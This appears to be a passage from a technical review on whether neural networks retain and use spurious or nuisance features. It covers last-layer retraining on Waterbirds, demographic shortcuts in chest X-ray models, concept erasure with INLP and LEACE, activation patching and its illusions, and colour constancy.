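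Kirichenko and colleagues checked this against a control much like an untrained baseline. They trained networks on the 0s and 1s alone, then tried to decode the bottom half from those networks. The control scored 92.5% on 7 and 9, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles, although its networks had never needed any of these distinctions. When the two halves agreed in every training image, only the networks for 7 and 9 clearly beat their control, so the scores for clothes and vehicles were no evidence that the networks had learned the core feature. Decoding beat the control on all three datasets when the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training images.

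A few exceptions to the spurious correlation are often enough for a network to learn the core feature, but it may learn a poorer version. On handwritten digits where colour, the spurious cue, matched the label 99.5% of the time, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%, while a network trained on digits without the correlation reached 94.5%. Part of the loss was in the features, and no choice of last-layer weights could recover it.

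Reliance on texture is even harder to correct by retraining only the last layer. When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies 21.4% of images by shape. Retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### Does robust training give better features?

If a new last layer can repair an ordinary network, group DRO may also work mainly by improving the last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer, to networks trained ordinarily and with group DRO. If group DRO produced a better representation of the bird, its networks should still perform better after this retraining.

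| Waterbirds, worst group | With its own last layer | With a retrained last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 90% |

Retraining the last layer removed group DRO's advantage over ordinary training. Across six image and text datasets, no robust method then beat ordinary training by more than one or two points. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, so their last layer was already close to optimal. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that robust training helps mainly by weighting the learned features better.

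The choice of starting network mattered much more. A ConvNext network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet reached 97.2% on Waterbirds after ordinary training and a new last layer. It reached 94% even without any training on Waterbirds, partly because the larger ImageNet has many of the same bird species as classes. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

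Comparing training methods by retraining the last layer on balanced data tests only how well each network represents the core feature. Suppose one network's last hidden layer encodes both the type of bird and the background, and another's encodes only the type of bird. A last layer retrained on balanced data does equally well on both, so equal scores can't show whether group DRO removed the background from the features or left it there.

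### Is the background still there?

For networks trained in the ordinary way, their own mistakes show that the last hidden layer retains the background. Before retraining, the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, w·h + b. If water birds get a lower average score on land than on water, then

w·(average h on land) < w·(average h on water)

so the average activation vector must differ between the two backgrounds. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, a linear probe can then predict the background of water-bird pictures better than a constant guess. The faulty last layer was itself a crude background probe.

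Deep feature reweighting retrains only the final linear layer, so the activations in the last hidden layer stay the same. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that this retraining changes how much each feature contributes to the output but not how well a linear probe can decode the spurious attribute. The last hidden layer still retains the background, but the network's output is much less sensitive to it.

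Izmailov and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to predict the background in Waterbirds images from the last hidden layer of 78 networks, using balanced images to avoid inflated scores. They tested each network before and after ordinary training on the biased images. Worst-group accuracy for the background was roughly 80% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing, and ordinary training didn't consistently raise or lower it.

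On CelebA, gender became harder to decode from many of the networks during training. This is surprising, since 94% of the people labelled blond are women, which makes gender a useful clue to hair colour. One possible reason is that telling blond from dark hair requires only part of the gender information in a pretrained network. A network can evidently rely on a cue even as training makes that cue less decodable overall, so a drop in a probe's score is not a reliable sign that the network has stopped using a feature.

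Most of the starting networks in these tests were already pretrained, so the comparison shows the effect of the biased training rather than of training in general. The probes also covered only networks trained in the ordinary way, so it remains open whether group DRO networks retain the background to the same extent. They probably do, because a last layer on top of ordinary features can already nearly match the best group DRO results, so removing information from earlier layers would add little.

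### Separating the bird from the background

If the background remains in the activations, it might be possible to remove it. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tried this on frozen networks that had never been trained on Waterbirds. They knew the background of every training image and had a mask of the bird's pixels.

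Their simplest method was to delete neurons. For each neuron, they estimated how strongly each pixel influenced its activation, then subtracted the average influence of the background pixels from that of the bird pixels. They kept the neurons with the largest difference and trained a linear classifier on those. If every neuron responded only to the bird or only to the background, the method should have worked almost perfectly.

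It helped only a little, so they looked for better axes. They trained a linear map that splits the activation vector z into a part for the bird, z_y, a part for the background, z_c, and a remainder, z_n. The loss had four terms:

loss = error in predicting the bird from z_y + error in predicting the background from z_c + 10 × error in reconstructing z + 50 × dependence between z_y and z_c

They repeated images from the smaller groups until all four groups were equally common. Otherwise the last term would have penalised the real correlation between bird and background in the training set. The table gives the results for ResNet-50.

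| What the linear classifier received | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 2,048 activations | 60.2% |
| The 100 neurons most responsive to the bird | 67.7% |
| The bird part, z_y | 78.7% |
| The 20 strongest directions within z_y | 81.7% |
| All activations, with balanced training images | 82.9% |

Deleting neurons closed about a third of the gap between the first row and the last, the linear map closed about four-fifths, and keeping only the strongest directions of z_y closed nearly all of it. Darbinyan and colleagues stress that removing the background is not straightforward, even when it is fully known, because the representation is entangled. But their results suggest that most of this entanglement is linear and that a change of axes can undo it, much as Saha and colleagues found for content and style.

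Some networks mix bird and background in the same neurons more than others. In ResNet-50, randomly rotating the activations before selecting neurons made the results worse, so the original neurons partly separated bird from background. In DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, the neurons barely separated the two, and deleting neurons only made the results worse.

Any linear classifier on z_y is also a linear classifier on z, so the better solution was already available without the linear map. But training on biased images doesn't favor that solution, because the background predicts the label so well. Keeping only z_y helps by removing most of the directions the classifier would otherwise use to rely on the background.

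The 82.9% in the last row is the best that Darbinyan and colleagues got from classifiers with no weight penalty. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% from the ImageNet features with a penalty, so 82.9% isn't a limit for ResNet-50 in general. A good worst-group accuracy also doesn't prove that z_y contains no information about the background, so one would still have to probe z_y for it.

### Why the balanced data matter

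Researchers later questioned whether the balanced images were necessary. LaBonte and colleagues had reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer on held-out images improved worst-group accuracy even when those images were as unbalanced as the original training set. That would be hard to reconcile with the account so far, since data with the same bias should favor using the background as much in the new last layer as in the old one.

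In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first considered whether neural collapse could explain why retraining the last layer on held-out images can reduce bias. In neural collapse, the activations for all the training images of a class shrink towards a single point. This did not occur during a normal length of training on any of the four datasets they tested, and it was still incomplete on all four after more than three times as long. If it had occurred, the large groups would have determined where each class's point lay, and the original last layer would have been fitted to those points. Held-out images would not have collapsed, so a layer retrained on them might have been less biased.

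They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for the original training and for the retraining, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining clearly improved results only when its data were better balanced than the original training data, and worsened them when its data were less balanced. On Waterbirds and a set of online comments, the results of retraining at a given balance had a correlation above 0.9 with the results of training a whole network at that balance.

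Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier successes to hidden differences in how balanced the data were. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, where about half of the land birds are on water. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, doesn't use group labels but gives more weight to images the original network did badly on. These tend to come from the small groups, so the weighting partly balances the data.

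This fits the evidence that the background stays in the features. A last layer trained on balanced images makes little use of it, but a new last layer trained afterward on biased images can use it again.

### Race and age in chest X-rays

Izmailov and colleagues also tested models that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Most of the positive images show a chest drain, which treats the condition and so is a spurious cue for diagnosing it. Training a new last layer often brought little improvement, which they take as a sign that the original layer already weighted the features properly.

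Networks can also detect cues that, unlike a chest drain, people cannot see in an X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks trained to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from other hospitals. Obvious proxies did not explain the result, since body-mass index alone gave 0.55 and the pattern of diseases 0.61. Because these networks were trained to predict race, the experiment shows that the images contain the information, but not whether a network trained to detect disease retains or uses it.

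A common test for whether a disease network uses race is to train a linear probe for race on the frozen network. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue that a successful probe is not enough to establish that the network uses race in its diagnoses. The network may give no weight to the features the probe relies on, like the network that ignores the cue in the reflectance example.

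Unequal error rates don't show that a network uses race either, because the patient groups can differ in other ways. Suppose a network detects a disease in 90% of affected patients over 60 and in 70% of younger ones. If 80% of the affected patients in one racial group are over 60, but only 40% in another, the detection rates are 86% and 78%, even if race doesn't influence the network. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled their test sets to make the groups more alike in such respects, and part of the disparity disappeared. They also examined whether the main directions of variation that separated sick from healthy patients also separated the demographic groups. If those directions don't separate the groups, the diagnosis is less likely to depend on group membership.

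Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) went a step further in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* by changing how strongly a network encodes an attribute. Their networks have shared layers followed by two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the patient's age. During training, the shared layers follow a combined gradient:

gradient of the diagnosis loss + λ × gradient of the age loss

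A positive λ pushes the shared layers to encode age more strongly, and a negative λ pushes them to encode it less. When λ = 0, only the diagnosis task affects how strongly they encode age. The researchers train a series of networks with different values of λ and freeze each one. They then measure how accurately a new output layer can predict age and how much the errors in diagnosis vary with age.

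If the unfairness grows as the encoding gets stronger, that is evidence that the networks use age as a shortcut. If it stays the same across the series, it probably has another source, such as less reliable labels for older patients. Brown and colleagues applied the test to radiology and dermatology models and found cases where shortcut learning did not cause the unfairness. Removing age from the representation would probably not help in those cases.

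The test provides stronger evidence than a single probe because it is an intervention, but it affects the whole training process. A negative λ may also weaken medically relevant features related to age, which can itself change the diagnosis. The measured encoding also depends on the predictor used, since training against a linear readout can push a feature into a nonlinear form, as it did in the follow-up to BlueDot's puzzle.

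Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared many disease classifiers in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* and concluded that such models use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for the shortcuts reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the fairest models on that data were not reliably the fairest at new hospitals. Models that encoded demographic attributes less strongly were often fairer at the new hospitals. The amount of demographic information a network's representation retains may therefore matter when the network is used on other populations, even if its decisions look fair on data like its training data.

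## Does the network use the nuisance information it retains?

A probe can show that a layer retains information about the lighting, but not whether later layers use it. To find out, an experimenter has to change that information inside the network and see whether the output changes. The usual methods either remove the information or replace it with information from another input. Both have revealed features that probes read easily but that seem to have no influence on the output. Both can also give wrong results, by missing a feature that the network uses or by picking out one that it doesn't use.

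### Removing a feature with nullspace projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) deletes the directions that linear probes rely on:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the feature from the layer's activations h.
2. Remove the part of h that lies along the probe's weight vector. If w is that vector scaled to length 1, h becomes h − (w·h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

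For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), w·h is 2, so the edited vector is (2, 1) − 2(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The old probe now gives every input the same score.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test what BERT relies on when it predicts words. They removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's last layer and passed the edited activations on to the output step. If BERT uses the property there, its predictions should get worse. Because deleting any part of a layer can make predictions worse, they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Removing the property is evidence that BERT uses it only if it does more damage than the control.

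In this version of the experiment, BERT's input included the words it was predicting, and it got about 94% of them right before any information was removed.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (majority guess) | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85% (59%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 133 | 94% (86%) | 83.1% | 92.6% |
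| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92% (32%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 90% (13%) | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% (11%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes found the starts of phrases easily, but removing that information did not hurt performance. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced performance by 32 points, compared with about 4 for the random control. The last row is hard to interpret because BERT's layers have only 768 dimensions, and deleting any 738 of them ruins the model. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only about 0.09, although six cases are too few to rule out a real relationship.

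A second control tests whether INLP removed more than the intended property. Elazar and colleagues appended a code for the correct value of the property to each edited vector and retrained the output step. Restoring the 12 parts of speech this way raised word accuracy to 97.3%, so losing the part of speech is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. Restoring grammatical relations brought it to only 73.8%, so INLP had removed other things too.

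### Erasing with the smallest possible change

Belrose and colleagues designed the eraser in *LEACE* to do less damage. By their guardedness theorem, a linear probe can't beat a constant guess once every activation has zero covariance with the feature. Many edits achieve this. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, in mean squared distance, among all edits that multiply h by a matrix and add a constant:

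r(h) = h − M⁺QM(h − E[h])

The matrix M whitens the activations, making them uncorrelated with variance 1. Q keeps only the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the feature, and M⁺ reverses the whitening. The formula then subtracts the result from h.

If the feature is a single number n, the formula reduces to

r(h) = h − (n̂/v)c

where n̂ is the least-squares probe's prediction of n, measured from its average, v is the variance of that prediction, and c lists the covariance of each activation with n. LEACE therefore reads the feature along the probe's weights but subtracts it along c, the direction in which the layer actually varies with the feature. INLP uses the probe's weights for both steps.

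In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, and probes still beat the majority guess after INLP. The layer where editing did the most damage also depended on the eraser. When Belrose and colleagues edited one layer at a time, it was layer 6 with INLP and layer 11 with LEACE. Elazar and colleagues had also found the most damage at layer 11, using INLP and subtracting the effect of their random control.

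LEACE changes activations little enough that it can be applied at every layer in one run, a procedure called concept scrubbing. Concept scrubbing fits an eraser for the first layer, passes the edited activations on, fits the next eraser to the activations that reach the next layer, and so on. The table shows how many bits per byte three language models need to predict text, so higher numbers are worse. SAL is an earlier eraser that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations.

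| Edit at every layer | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Part of speech, LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 3.20 |
| Part of speech, SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 4.69 |

All three models clearly depend on part of speech, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the eraser. Someone using only SAL would conclude that LLaMA 7B, without part-of-speech information, predicts text worse than a model that uses only word frequencies, which has a loss of 2.90 bits.

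The same method works on nuisances. BERT's vectors for short biographies contain the subject's gender, which shouldn't affect a prediction of the person's profession. Erasing gender with LEACE lowered a profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But within a profession, the typical gap between how often it classified men and women correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, so the classifier had used gender or something correlated with it. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158.

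### Replacing a feature with activation patching

Activation patching changes a feature's value instead of deleting it. The experimenter runs the network on a source input and stores some of its activations. The experimenter then runs the network on a target input, replaces the corresponding activations with the stored ones, and computes the later layers from them. To test lighting, the source and target should show the same scene under different lighting.

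It matters how much the experimenter replaces. Overwriting a whole layer, when nothing bypasses it, simply reproduces the source's output. If the network names the cup correctly in both lights, the answer stays the same whether or not later layers use the lighting. The patch must therefore cover only the part of the layer that carries the nuisance, such as one unit, one image patch or one direction. For a direction v of length 1, the patched activations are

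h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)v

so the target takes the source's value along v and keeps its own values along all perpendicular directions.

| Intervention | If later layers ignore the nuisance | If later layers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the nuisance | output changes no more than with random directions | output changes more than with random directions |
| Patch in its value from another input | output stays the same | output shifts with the new value |

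### Features that decode well but seem to do nothing

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared probing with ablation, which sets units to zero, in AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. For each image class, they sorted the units of each layer into 16 equal groups by how active the units were in general and how much more they responded to that class than to others. They trained a probe to identify the class from each group, then ablated the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

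The probes did best on groups of units that strongly preferred the class and on groups that strongly preferred other classes. But ablating units that preferred other classes had no effect on recognising the class. In all four networks, the group that was both most selective for the class and most active mattered most. Ablating that group in one layer of AlexNet pushed the correct answer, "bookcase", down nearly 300 places in the ranking.

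Setting units to zero probably explains part of this mismatch. If a unit is inactive whenever the image shows a bookcase, a probe can use that inactivity to help detect bookcases. But zeroing the unit hardly affects how the network processes pictures of bookcases, because its activation is already close to zero. Patching in its activation from a picture of something else would be a stronger test.

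Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on a task with a known solution, closing nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. The depth, or number of open brackets, doesn't determine the type of the closing bracket, so it is a nuisance feature for that choice.

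In the basic version of the task, a linear probe's predictions of depth correlated with the true values at 0.67. Depth was also decodable in four harder versions, but removing the probe's directions in those versions did not reduce the network's accuracy at choosing the right closing bracket when its partner was at least ten positions back. In the same four versions, blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner reduced this accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4.

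A third variable, the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs, was also decodable. Removing the eight directions that best encoded it lowered performance by 1.5 points, whereas removing eight random directions lowered performance by 48.5 points.

These results don't show that the network never uses depth or distance. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on the output of the last layer, and removing the information there may have been too late, because attention has already located the matching bracket by that point. When they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that attention compares to compute its weights, the share of attention going to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They conclude that attention probably uses this information.

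### Decodable in one place, used in another

A vision transformer represents each image patch as a vector called a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the whole image, and the network computes its answer from that token. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles until its counts were always correct. They compared linear probes for the count with activation patching.

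| Token and layers | Linear probe for the count | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | poor | yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | above 90% | no |
| CLS token, middle layers | about 90% | no |
| CLS token, final layers | above 90% | yes |

The first row comes from a patch between two images, one containing objects A and B and the other containing only A. Huang and Chang copied A's token from the first image into the second, so that one picture of A replaced another. The answer changed from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. A's token must therefore have carried some information about the other object, even though a probe had trouble reading the total from it. This information seems to have been rough, because when the first image had three objects and the second had only one, copying the shared object's token raised the answer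 from 1 to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang report the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

The two mismatches for object tokens differ in strength. The network's output is computed only from the CLS token, so after attention has moved information there for the last time, object tokens cannot affect the output, however well they encode the count. The mismatch in the second row is therefore partly a consequence of the architecture. In the first row, the probes may have done badly for lack of data, since they had about 750 training images and each token has 768 entries.

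Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, looked for a similar mismatch in a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model played both speakers in 28 conversations about planning a research project. Each speaker had one of four levels of expertise, from high-school student to professor, but never stated it, so the model had to infer its partner's level from how the partner wrote.

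A linear probe identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy at layer 8 of 80, but its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected by chance by layer 40. For patching, Okamoto and Sarti took pairs of conversations that differed in the partner's level, and added the difference between their activations to one of the runs. They measured how much of that difference reached the last layer:

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

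p is a last-layer probe's confidence in the source partner's level. E is 0 if the patch has no effect on the probe and 1 if the probe responds as it does to the source. E was 0.01 for patches at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36, and above 0.90 from layer 40 onward. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this pattern.

Okamoto and Sarti conclude that the model encodes its partner's expertise early and uses it late. Their main measure doesn't establish the late use, because it tracks a probe at the last layer, where the partner's expertise is barely decodable, rather than the model's words. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely next words, but the overall probability distributions differed by only about 10⁻⁸. The evidence that late changes reach the last layer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they affect what the model writes. All of this evidence comes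 from one model and a small set of artificial conversations.

### Why an intervention may have no effect

An intervention can fail to change the output because the network has the same information elsewhere. Suppose two attention connections each carry the subject of a sentence, and either is enough for the network to choose the right verb. Blocking one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

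Sharma and colleagues found a similar case when they trained four small transformers to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of them, blocking the second layer's connection to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer also carried some of the information, and accuracy fell sharply only when they blocked both layers' connections.

Redundancy could also explain some of the cases in which information could be decoded but seemed unused. When Huang and Chang patched the CLS token in a middle layer, the object tokens kept their original information, and later attention steps could write the original count back into CLS. In the study of expertise, the patch at layer 8 left the rest of the conversation unchanged, so later layers could work out the partner's level again. A null result in either case shows that the patched copy didn't determine the output by itself,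 but the network may still have used the information.

Later layers can also rebuild what an eraser removes. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. INLP removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers may have recovered the property from nonlinear traces. Concept scrubbing addresses this by erasing the feature at every layer, although each eraser still targets only linear information.

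*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on language models in which later components act as backups only after an experimenter ablates an attention head. These components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input, so the measured effect combines what the head normally does with how the rest of the network responds to losing it.

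### Why removal may harm a network that ignores the feature

A drop in performance can be just as misleading. Kumar, Tan and Sharma prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe for one feature may also use another, even if the first feature alone predicts the probe's labels perfectly. If the probe uses both features, INLP deletes part of each.

Suppose a layer holds (m, p), where the sign of m gives the type of bird and the sign of p gives the background, with positive values meaning water in both cases. The layer's activations are (1, 1) and (1, 2) for water birds on water, and (1, −3) for a water bird on land. Land birds have the same values with both signs reversed. The sign of p alone is enough to identify every background. But the probe in the proof maximises the margin, which is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example.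 Using only p gives a margin of 1, while giving m and p equal weight gives 1.41. The probe therefore uses both, and one round of INLP changes the layer as follows:

| Water bird | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| on water, weak background cue | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| on water, strong background cue | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| on land | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

Before INLP, a classifier that uses only the first number classified all of these birds correctly without using the background. After INLP, it has no basis for classifying the first bird, gets the second wrong, and gives the third a higher score than before. INLP has made the classifier depend on the background.

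Further rounds of INLP can destroy the bird information altogether. If birds and backgrounds match in 95% of the photographs, a probe can still predict the background from the bird after every direct trace of the background is gone. INLP stops only when no probe predicts the background better than always guessing the most common one, so it has to remove the bird information too.

Kumar and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method for removing a feature from a network's representations, on text classifiers that they had trained not to use that feature. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the feature was the presence of words such as "nobody". All its training examples had the same value of the feature, so it had nothing to learn from it. Removing the feature should therefore have made no difference, but the classifier guessed at random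 afterward unless the feature and label were uncorrelated in the data used for INLP.

Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial dataset, the classifier had to detect number words, and INLP was meant to remove sentence length. When length agreed with the label in 80% of cases, accuracy began to fall at the seventh round. At that point, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before INLP began. Kumar and colleagues found related faults in adversarial training, which shortcut testing uses to weaken an attribute in X-ray models.

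Someone using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that these classifiers used the feature. The method's random control wouldn't prevent the mistake, because removing random directions rarely removes as much of the task feature as removing the directions found by a probe for a correlated feature. Restoring the removed property might not reveal the mistake either. If the property agrees with the label 80% of the time, a retrained output layer can reach 80% accuracy from the property alone.

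Belrose and colleagues accept that INLP causes collateral damage and offer LEACE as a remedy. LEACE makes a much smaller edit, but it still alters the label feature when that feature is correlated with the nuisance. Suppose a layer holds (y, n), where y is 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, n is 1 for a water background and −1 for a land background, and the two agree in 95% of photographs. The covariance of y with n is then 0.9, and LEACE turns the layer into (y − 0.9n, 0). A classifier that reads only the first number gave every water bird a score of 1 before the edit, but afterward it gives 0.1 to a water bird on water and 1.9 to one on land. Any eraser that leaves no linear trace of the background in these photographs must alter y, because y predicts the background.

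Fitting the eraser on balanced photographs avoids this problem, because the covariance between y and n is then zero and LEACE deletes n without affecting y. Kumar and colleagues also suggest checking the eraser on a network known to ignore the feature. If erasure changes that network's output, a change in the output of the network under study is weak evidence that it uses the feature.

### Patching a path that is normally dormant

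Patching along a single direction can create an effect that the nuisance doesn't normally have. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden layer holds (x, 0, x), and the output is the third number plus twice the second. The first number has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always 0.

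For an input of 1, the hidden layer is (1, 0, 1). For an input of 3, it is (3, 0, 3). Patching either the first or the second number alone from the input of 3 into the input of 1 does not change the output. But patching along the direction halfway between their axes, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives (2, 1, 1), because the difference in the first number moves the second away from 0. The output is then 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as for an input of 3.

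An ignored nuisance feature is well suited to producing this illusion because it varies between inputs but has no effect of its own on the output. Researchers often use gradient descent to search for a direction that changes the output as desired when patched. This search could combine an ignored lighting feature with a dormant direction, making the network appear to use lighting.

Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". The model normally predicts the name that appears only once, here Anna. They swapped the order of the first two names in the source sentence and patched the model to make it favour the wrong name. Their score is the percentage by which the patch reduces the difference in logits between the right name and the wrong one.

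One candidate was the feedforward block of a middle layer, which processes each token separately. Another was the residual stream at the same depth, the running sum of the outputs of all layers so far.

| What they patched | Feedforward activations | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by gradient descent | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

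Patching all the feedforward activations slightly helped the model, but patching a single direction among them removed nearly half its preference. This contrast is a reason to doubt that the model normally uses that direction. The feedforward block turns 3,072 activations into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect anything downstream. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. The same step made little difference in the residual stream, as one would expect if the model uses the direction patched there.

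Makelov and colleagues raise the possible objection that whether the effect is an illusion depends on which axes one treats as real. In the small example, one can rotate the axes of the hidden layer so that the misleading direction carries x and the other two rotated axes form a disconnected and dormant pair. The claim that a network ignores a nuisance depends on the choice of axes in the same way. Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar rotation in GPT-2 would have to mix the feedforward activations with activations from other parts of the model, which the architecture keeps separate. They also think it implausible that the feedforward block contains two real effects that normally cancel, because their results suggest that almost every feedforward layer between two communicating parts of a transformer would have to contain such a pair.

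An effect that remains after these checks shows that the network depends on the nuisance, but not how the network uses it. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. If patching the lighting changes a network's estimate of a surface's reflectance, the network may be using the lighting to infer the reflectance or subtracting it to keep the estimate steady. Distinguishing these uses requires predicting the direction and size of the change.

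## Does the network ignore a retained nuisance or compensate for it?

If a network compensates for the light, then raising the illumination value stored in one of its layers, and changing nothing else, should lower its estimate of a surface's reflectance. If it ignores the light, the estimate should stay the same. An experimenter can run this test only after deciding which parts of the layer to treat as separate, because a change of axes turns one case into the other. No one appears to have published such a test on a network trained for colour or lightness constancy. Researchers have instead altered the images, and their results show that these networks use an object's surroundings to correct for the light, but not how the hidden layers do it.

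### Discounting the illuminant

One explanation of colour constancy, the tendency of a surface to keep its apparent colour when the light changes, is that vision works out the colour of the light and then corrects for it, which is compensation. McCann (2005), in *Do humans discount the illuminant?*, credits the nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz with the phrase for this, "discounting the illuminant". *Rethinking Colour Constancy* notes that researchers commonly reduce the problem of colour constancy to these two steps. In the reflectance example, the steps are finding n and subtracting it from a.

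In a rival account, the visual system doesn't estimate the light. The eye has three types of cone, which respond most to long, medium or short wavelengths. According to *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception*, the ratio of a cone type's responses to two surfaces stays constant when natural light changes, although the colour of the light can't be worked out from the ratio. A visual system could therefore compare surfaces with each other without representing the light. *Misidentifying illuminant changes in natural scenes* uses the term "relational colour constancy" for the constancy of perceived relations between surfaces, and reports cases where it fails.

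Experiments on people don't clearly favour either account. *Color Constancy* (Foster, 2011) reviews evidence that people don't directly use estimates of the light. In one experiment, people looking at a complex scene did not notice that the light changed from yellowish to strongly bluish across it. In another, people matched the illumination in two chambers and then matched a surface, but the two sets of matches were inconsistent. Cone ratios don't predict people's judgements well either. In *Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias*, people adjusted a colour until it looked grey under 40 coloured lights. Their settings were closer to the light that a real grey surface would have reflected than to the predictions based on cone ratios.

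The two accounts can also describe exactly the same computation. Suppose a surface sends out light a, in log units, and its k neighbours send out b₁ to b_k. One network estimates the light as the neighbours' average and subtracts it. Another compares the surface with each neighbour separately and averages the results, which are ratios because the units are logarithmic:

a − (b₁ + … + b_k)/k = [(a − b₁) + … + (a − b_k)]/k

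The networks give the same answer to every image, including images designed to mislead them. Foster makes the related point that Retinex, a family of models based on ratios, essentially estimates the light when it normalises those ratios.

A linear probe on the input can't separate the accounts either. If the light and the neighbours' reflectances are independent and have variance 1, a probe on the signals from k neighbours predicts the light with an R² of k/(k + 1), which is 0.95 for 20 neighbours. It succeeds even if the network computes only differences between signals. At the next step, one network has a unit that holds the average of the neighbours' signals, while the other has only differences. Patching the average would change the output of the network that computes it.

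Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about double-opponent neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. These neurons respond to colour contrasts between neighbouring parts of an image, and a common hypothesis is that they discount the light. In *Primary visual cortex contributes to color constancy*, Gao and Li (2024) argue that the neurons encode it. They trained a small model of V1, with one layer of filters, a normalisation step and a two-layer decoder, to predict the colour of the light from labelled photographs. On one dataset, the median angle between the predicted and true colours was about 1.9 to 2.0 degrees across four versions of the model. Many of the learned filters resembled double-opponent neurons. When Gao and Li trained the model to discount the light instead, it learned no clear filters.

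This shows that double-opponent filters can supply information about the light. It is weaker evidence about what the brain uses them for, because the training labels required the model to encode the light. A version with only double-opponent filters also did not differ significantly from one with only simple-cell filters, in which red and green have the same sign. The advantage Gao and Li claim for double-opponent cells is mainly that fewer are needed, since 119 blue-sensitive ones did about as well as 969 simple cells. A network can also both encode the light and compensate for it. One with the layer (s + n, n) encodes the light and then subtracts it, so identifying compensation requires examining what the next step does with the encoded value.

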